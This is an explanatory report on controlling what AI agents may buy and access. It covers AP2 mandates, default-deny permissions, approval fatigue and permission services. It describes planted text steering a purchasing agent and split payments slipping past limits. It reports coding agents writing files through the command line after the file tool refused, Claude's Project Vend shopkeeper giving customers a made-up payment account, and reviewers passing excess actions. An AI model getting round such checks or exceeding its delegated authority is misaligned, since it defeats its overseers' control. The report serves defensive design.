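| Company | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The checkout mandate is valid and matches the cart that the merchant signed. |
| Credential provider and, where relevant, the card network | The payment mandate is valid. |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment token is for this checkout. |

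A buyer who will be absent can sign "open" mandates in advance. These contain conditions instead of a final cart, as well as the agent's public key and preferably a short expiry time. When the agent finds an offer that meets the conditions, it signs the final mandates itself. The merchant and the credential provider then check the purchase against the buyer's conditions.

In the documentation's example, the buyer authorises one pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to 200 dollars, and the mandates expire after an hour. These conditions leave the agent almost no choice, and it buys the pair for 199 dollars.

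A broader mandate leaves much more for the agent to decide. Another of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. The standard conditions can list merchants, products, quantities and amounts, but they cannot express "close to the main stage". Unless somebody lists the acceptable tickets or defines a new condition, planted text could steer the agent to the worst seats at the full price. AP2 relies on the conditions to limit the damage from such attacks, so a loose mandate gives little protection. A merchant that is unsure what the buyer wants can insist that the buyer return and confirm.

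AP2 also has to deal with split purchases. Its "amount range" condition applies to each payment separately, so if a buyer allows repeated payments of up to 10,000 dollars, three payments of 9,000 will pass. A separate "budget" condition limits the total, and whoever checks it must keep a running sum. A company that signs several mandates still needs a total across all of them, as with the token budgets in Prakash's protocol.

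The limits also need clearer units. AP2 payments are in cents, so 199 dollars is 19900, but one sample limit is 100.50 and the budget field doesn't specify a unit. If one program writes a budget of 100000 in cents and another reads it as dollars, the limit rises from 1,000 dollars to 100,000.

An agent might use an open mandate for several checkouts at once. AP2 forbids the agent from using the mandate again until it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt, but payment companies may choose whether to reject overlapping mandates. This is surprising because AP2 is designed to treat the agent as a potential attacker. A company that uses AP2 should require its credential provider to reject overlapping mandates.

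The signed records can help settle a dispute by showing what the buyer approved. They don't determine who must bear a loss, and AP2 doesn't cover dispute resolution or delegation from one shopping agent to another. The mandates also don't record whether the goods arrived, so a company would still need to match deliveries with its orders.

Sixty organisations endorsed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) at its launch, and version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. But in July, *AP2* (2026), a guide by the software company Lumar, rated adoption as "early pilots", with no upward trend. Standards work will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys.

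### The card networks' schemes

Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for purchases by agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to a registered agent, so the agent never needs the number. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, which helps the shop distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated visitors.

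Visa's signature helps a merchant recognise an agent, Mastercard's token limits who can use a card credential, and AP2's mandates record what the buyer approved. These schemes can be used together, since an AP2 credential provider may obtain a restricted token from a card network.

All three were designed mainly for shopping. A hospital that orders gloves on credit and pays the invoice by bank transfer a month later would still depend on its own purchasing system for most of its controls.

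### Purchasing agents in use

Much of the advice on purchasing agents relies on invented examples. Bradshaw's agent, which changed suppliers' bank details within two weeks, was hypothetical. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the chief executive of the security company Xage, also describes a hypothetical agent, one that summarises documents for a government purchasing specialist.

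In Project Vend, a very small real-world test of a purchasing agent in 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model could research products, decide what to stock, set prices and talk to customers. Its power to buy was less direct than it appeared, because its emails went to Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner, which played the wholesaler and restocked the shop.

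The agent lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. No attacker was involved, and requiring the agent to take account details only from a fixed record would have prevented the payment error.

Anthropic later added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. The two agents had separate duties, but the supervisor was a poor check on the shopkeeper. Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up reported that the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

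## Why is default deny hard to put into practice?

Default deny blocks legitimate work whenever somebody has forgotten to write a permission that the work needs. Such gaps are hard to avoid when a task is open-ended. If a hospital asks an agent to sort out a late delivery of gloves, the agent may need to check the order, email the supplier or buy from another company, and nobody knows which until the agent starts.

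### Why teams grant too much

Saltzer and Schroeder favoured default deny partly because people complain about missing permissions but don't notice excess ones. This imbalance also puts steady pressure on administrators to widen permissions. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns about teams that add permissions after each "access denied" error without asking whether the agent should have needed the access. Each addition is small, so no single review reveals how much the agent's access has grown.

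The available permissions are often too broad. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *PAuth* that OAuth typically gives an agent general access to a bank's transfer function, even when the user only asked it to send 100 dollars to Bob. They propose deriving the permission from the task itself.

According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for granting employees access by job role because nobody could change each person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the agent's permissions when it assigns the task.

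There may be no single right answer, however. To find out when the gloves will arrive, an agent could read either the purchasing officer's email or the supplier's order page. Either permission would be enough, and neither includes the other, so "least privilege" doesn't determine which to grant. Ranking permissions by level may not help. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where programs can request data or actions) and one that reaches 11. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

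### Can a model write the permissions?

A language model can translate an organisation's written rules into a formal policy, but it makes dangerous mistakes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) tested this on 372 rules. A single prompt produced a correct policy for 15.3 per cent of them. Splitting each rule into parts, checking the parts against a list of valid terms and testing the result raised the figure to 50.3 per cent. A policy also had to pass a style checker to count as correct, so some failures may have been harmless.

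With the single prompt, the model got 62.5 per cent of prohibitions wrong, often by setting the default to "refuse" and leaving out the prohibition itself. A broader permission elsewhere could then allow the forbidden action. Another common mistake was changing "the assigned nurse" to "any nurse". The longer procedure still got one prohibition in eight wrong.

These mistakes are hard to spot because the policies run normally. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that should let developers read "project-data/\*" but writes "project-\*", which would also cover a folder called "project-salaries". Automatic tests may miss most such mistakes. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that five automatic tests caught only 9.2 per cent of the errors researchers planted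 in correct policies. In the paper's newer design, the model fills in a fixed template for each sentence and ordinary code builds the policy. This prevents coding mistakes, but the model can still misread the sentence.

Models make errors in both directions when they predict which permissions a task will need. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* asked models to set file permissions for 120 tasks. They often left out permissions that the task required while granting others that it didn't. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Models did better when they first imagined the whole task and listed everything it might need, then checked each item separately.

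Models have done better on narrower questions:

- *SkillScope* (2026) judged whether a particular action went beyond a given task. It missed about 7 per cent of the excessive actions, and about 6.5 per cent of the actions it flagged were legitimate.
- *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) had a model label the permissions that office tasks needed. On a sample of 60 tasks, 4.4 per cent of its decisions wrongly denied a permission. People had made the mistake in half of the 20 disagreements between them and the model, so handwritten permissions aren't a perfect standard either.
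- *PRISM* (2026) learned which tools a task needs by experimenting in a test environment that it could reset. Its predictions were 88.7 per cent accurate, and its permissions cut the damage an attacker could reach to 15.9 per cent of the damage possible with full access. Agents completed 78.2 per cent of their tasks under these permissions.

A test that counts only successful attacks can miss excess permissions, because the agent may never use them. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether five defences would allow tool calls that weren't needed for 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks. In one task, the agent has to update a rent payment, and the defence should refuse a call that redirects a different payment to a stranger. Two of the defences allowed almost the same amount of excess access, but the task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with one than with the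 other.

For now, the best use of a model is to draft permissions that people and ordinary software then check. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone are testing this for network access. Biometric Update reports that they try each policy in a dry run, require a person's approval for high-risk changes, introduce the policy gradually, and test the system with conflicting or incomplete data. A hospital could do the same and also require a reason and an expiry date each time someone widens a permission after an error.

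### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue or consent fatigue. This makes it hard to fix an incomplete list of permissions by asking a person about everything it doesn't cover. NIST's *Back to the Future*, the August 2026 post that listed too many approval requests as a bad habit, compares the problem to attacks in which a thief with a stolen password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve". Reflexive approvals also damage the audit trail, because the log records that a person authorised actions nobody really considered.

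The best measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt. It also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. Anthropic used these results to promote its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files.

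Approval also fails when people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review was a factor in 105. Eighty of these involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

Pressure to finish work also makes default deny hard to put into practice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because they need to keep working, not because they trust the agent more. The study suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user can undo the action.

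### Approving a plan in advance

NIST describes "flight plans" as a possible solution. A person approves the agent's intended actions once, before it starts. For the late gloves, a plan might look like this:

1. Read the order and its delivery record.
2. Ask the supplier for a delivery date, using the email address on file.
3. If the gloves won't arrive by Friday, order up to 100 boxes from either of two approved suppliers, for no more than 1,000 dollars.

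The decision point would turn these steps into permissions that expire on Friday. If both suppliers were out of stock, the agent would have to return with a new plan. The agent should write the plan before it reads the supplier's reply, because text planted in the reply could influence what the person is asked to approve. The person should also see the exact permissions, since a sensible description could hide broad ones.

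Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single prompts, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. However, they may reject a plan because it is a poor way to write the software, so the higher rate doesn't show that people notice dangerous steps.

### Asking only about exceptions

An organisation can also let fixed rules or a reviewing model handle routine actions and ask a person about the rest. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three arrangements. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

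| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The participants who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The difference between the two arrangements with fewer prompts was not statistically reliable. The simulation had no real consequences and lasted about 11 minutes, so it provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day.

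A reviewing model reduces the number of permission prompts but also makes mistakes. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of Claude Code's automatic reviewer on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. The reviewer let through 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and stopped 19.8 per cent of those that were authorised. Anthropic's much better result came from plainly dangerous commands. The reviewer is therefore weakest when the user has left the permission vague, which is also when a written rule would help most.

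Software can also learn to predict a user's answers to permission requests. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that predictions were 94.4 per cent accurate when the system was confident, and 66.9 per cent accurate overall for users with no history. But if a tired user approved requests carelessly, a system trained on those approvals may approve the same kinds of request, only faster.

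Each method suits different work:

| Method | Suitable work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A few serious actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details | People stop reading when there are many requests. |
| Approve a plan | Tasks with foreseeable steps, such as replacing a late order | An open-ended task may soon depart from the plan. |
| Approve exceptions | Frequent actions that are easy to undo, such as drafting replies | A harmful action may not be treated as an exception. |

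Asking people to approve only exceptions reduces the number of prompts, but this helps only if the remaining prompts cover the harmful actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated this approach, assuming that people became more likely to approve with each prompt. Under a policy that prompted people only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31 per cent of sessions, mostly through actions that no longer triggered a prompt.

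### Systems that can't limit an agent

Many older systems offer one shared account and no separate permission for each action. Suppose a hospital's stock system has an account that can look up gloves, change quantities and delete suppliers. Even a well-written rule that limits an agent to looking up gloves is useless if the system can't enforce it.

The hospital can build a wrapper, a small program that holds the account's password and offers the agent a few narrow functions, such as "look up stock". It can also use a gateway, which checks requests to many systems in one place. Wrappers suit systems with only a few useful operations, but somebody has to write each function and update it when the old system changes. The stock system's log shows only the shared account, so the wrapper must record which agent made each request.

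A gateway that checks only where a request is going is simpler but less precise than one that also checks what the request does. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents in which a proxy could limit which websites an agent reached but not what the agent did there. To check individual operations, the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic. In a hospital, a gateway that decrypts traffic could expose passwords and patient records to an attacker who took it over.

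Both methods fail if the agent can still reach the old system directly. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding agents and found that when the file tool refused to write to a file, the agent could write to it through the command line. The hospital's agent could likewise bypass the wrapper if the shared password remained in a settings file.

To close the direct route, the hospital should change the password, give the new one only to the wrapper, and block network connections to the stock system from anywhere else. It should then test that the direct route no longer works. But other programs may use the same account, and changing the password could stop a nightly stock report or an automatic order, so the hospital has to find those programs first. If it can't safely close the route, it can give the agent a read-only copy of the stock data, kept on a separate machine.

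### When the permission service stops

If a system fails closed, a fault in the permission service stops every agent that depends on it. If agents make N requests and the service is available for a fraction A of the time, the expected number of refusals caused by faults is:

> lost requests = N × (1 − A)

Suppose a bank's agents make 200,000 requests a day and its permission service is available 99.9 per cent of the time. Under default deny, an average of 200 requests would fail each day, or 6,000 in a 30-day month. These failures would probably happen close together. A single 43-minute outage would stop all the agents, and about 139 requests would fail each minute.

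The result changes considerably with the design:

| Design | Availability | Time lost in 30 days | Requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permission service | 99.9% | 43 minutes | 6,000 |
| Separate permission, identity and logging services, all of them needed | 99.7% | 2.2 hours | about 18,000 |
| Two copies of the permission service, either of which is enough | 99.9999% | 2.6 seconds | 6 |

The last two rows assume that the services fail independently and that each is available 99.9 per cent of the time. Real copies are less independent, because a faulty policy update can stop both at once. The bank should update one copy first and keep the previous policy ready.

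During a failure, the bank has to choose between delaying legitimate requests and letting unchecked ones through. If one request in 1,000 would normally be refused, failing open for 43 minutes would avoid 6,000 delays but let through about six bad requests. The real number of bad requests could be much higher, because an attacker could save them for the next failure or cause one deliberately.

The bank could reasonably let agents keep reading published exchange rates without a check. It should hold refunds in a queue until the service returns, then check each one. It should release the queue gradually, because thousands of waiting requests could overload the service again.

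Another option is to ask a person to decide when a check fails, as Yan's prototype does. This could work for one user, but no office could carefully review 139 requests a minute. The bank could reserve human review for a few urgent payments, much as hospitals give clinicians a separate route to patient records.

### How widely do organisations do this?

There is little independent data on how many organisations apply default deny to agents. NIST wrote in August that zero trust was becoming more common, but that granting access only when needed and minimising standing permissions were not yet standard practice everywhere. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found few documented deployments that could reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let people challenge it afterwards.

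The basic tools are available. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identified 16 products that let people limit what an agent can reach. But a product may offer such limits without denying access by default, and customers may not use the limits.

### Who pays for a wrongful refusal?

The security team gets the blame if an agent leaks patient records, but it is seldom affected when its strict rule blocks legitimate work. A patient may wait longer for an appointment, or a supplier for payment. They often can't see the rule or ask anyone to change it, like the creditworthy applicants who were turned away because they had only one working way to receive a security code.

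Stricter policies can also leave organisations with agents that complete fewer tasks and cost more to run. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. The share of tasks they completed fell by up to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost of running them rose by up to 167.3 per cent. The effect varied by model, and the test did not measure how much security the stricter policies added.

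When refusals become annoying enough, employees find ways around them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A strict rule can therefore protect an organisation less than a looser one that people are willing to follow.

An organisation should record wrongful refusals as carefully as security incidents, including who was affected and how long the correction took. The department that owns the rule should pay for the extra staff time and answer complaints by a fixed deadline. Customers and patients also need a person to contact, because they can't correct a permission themselves and may not know an agent was involved.
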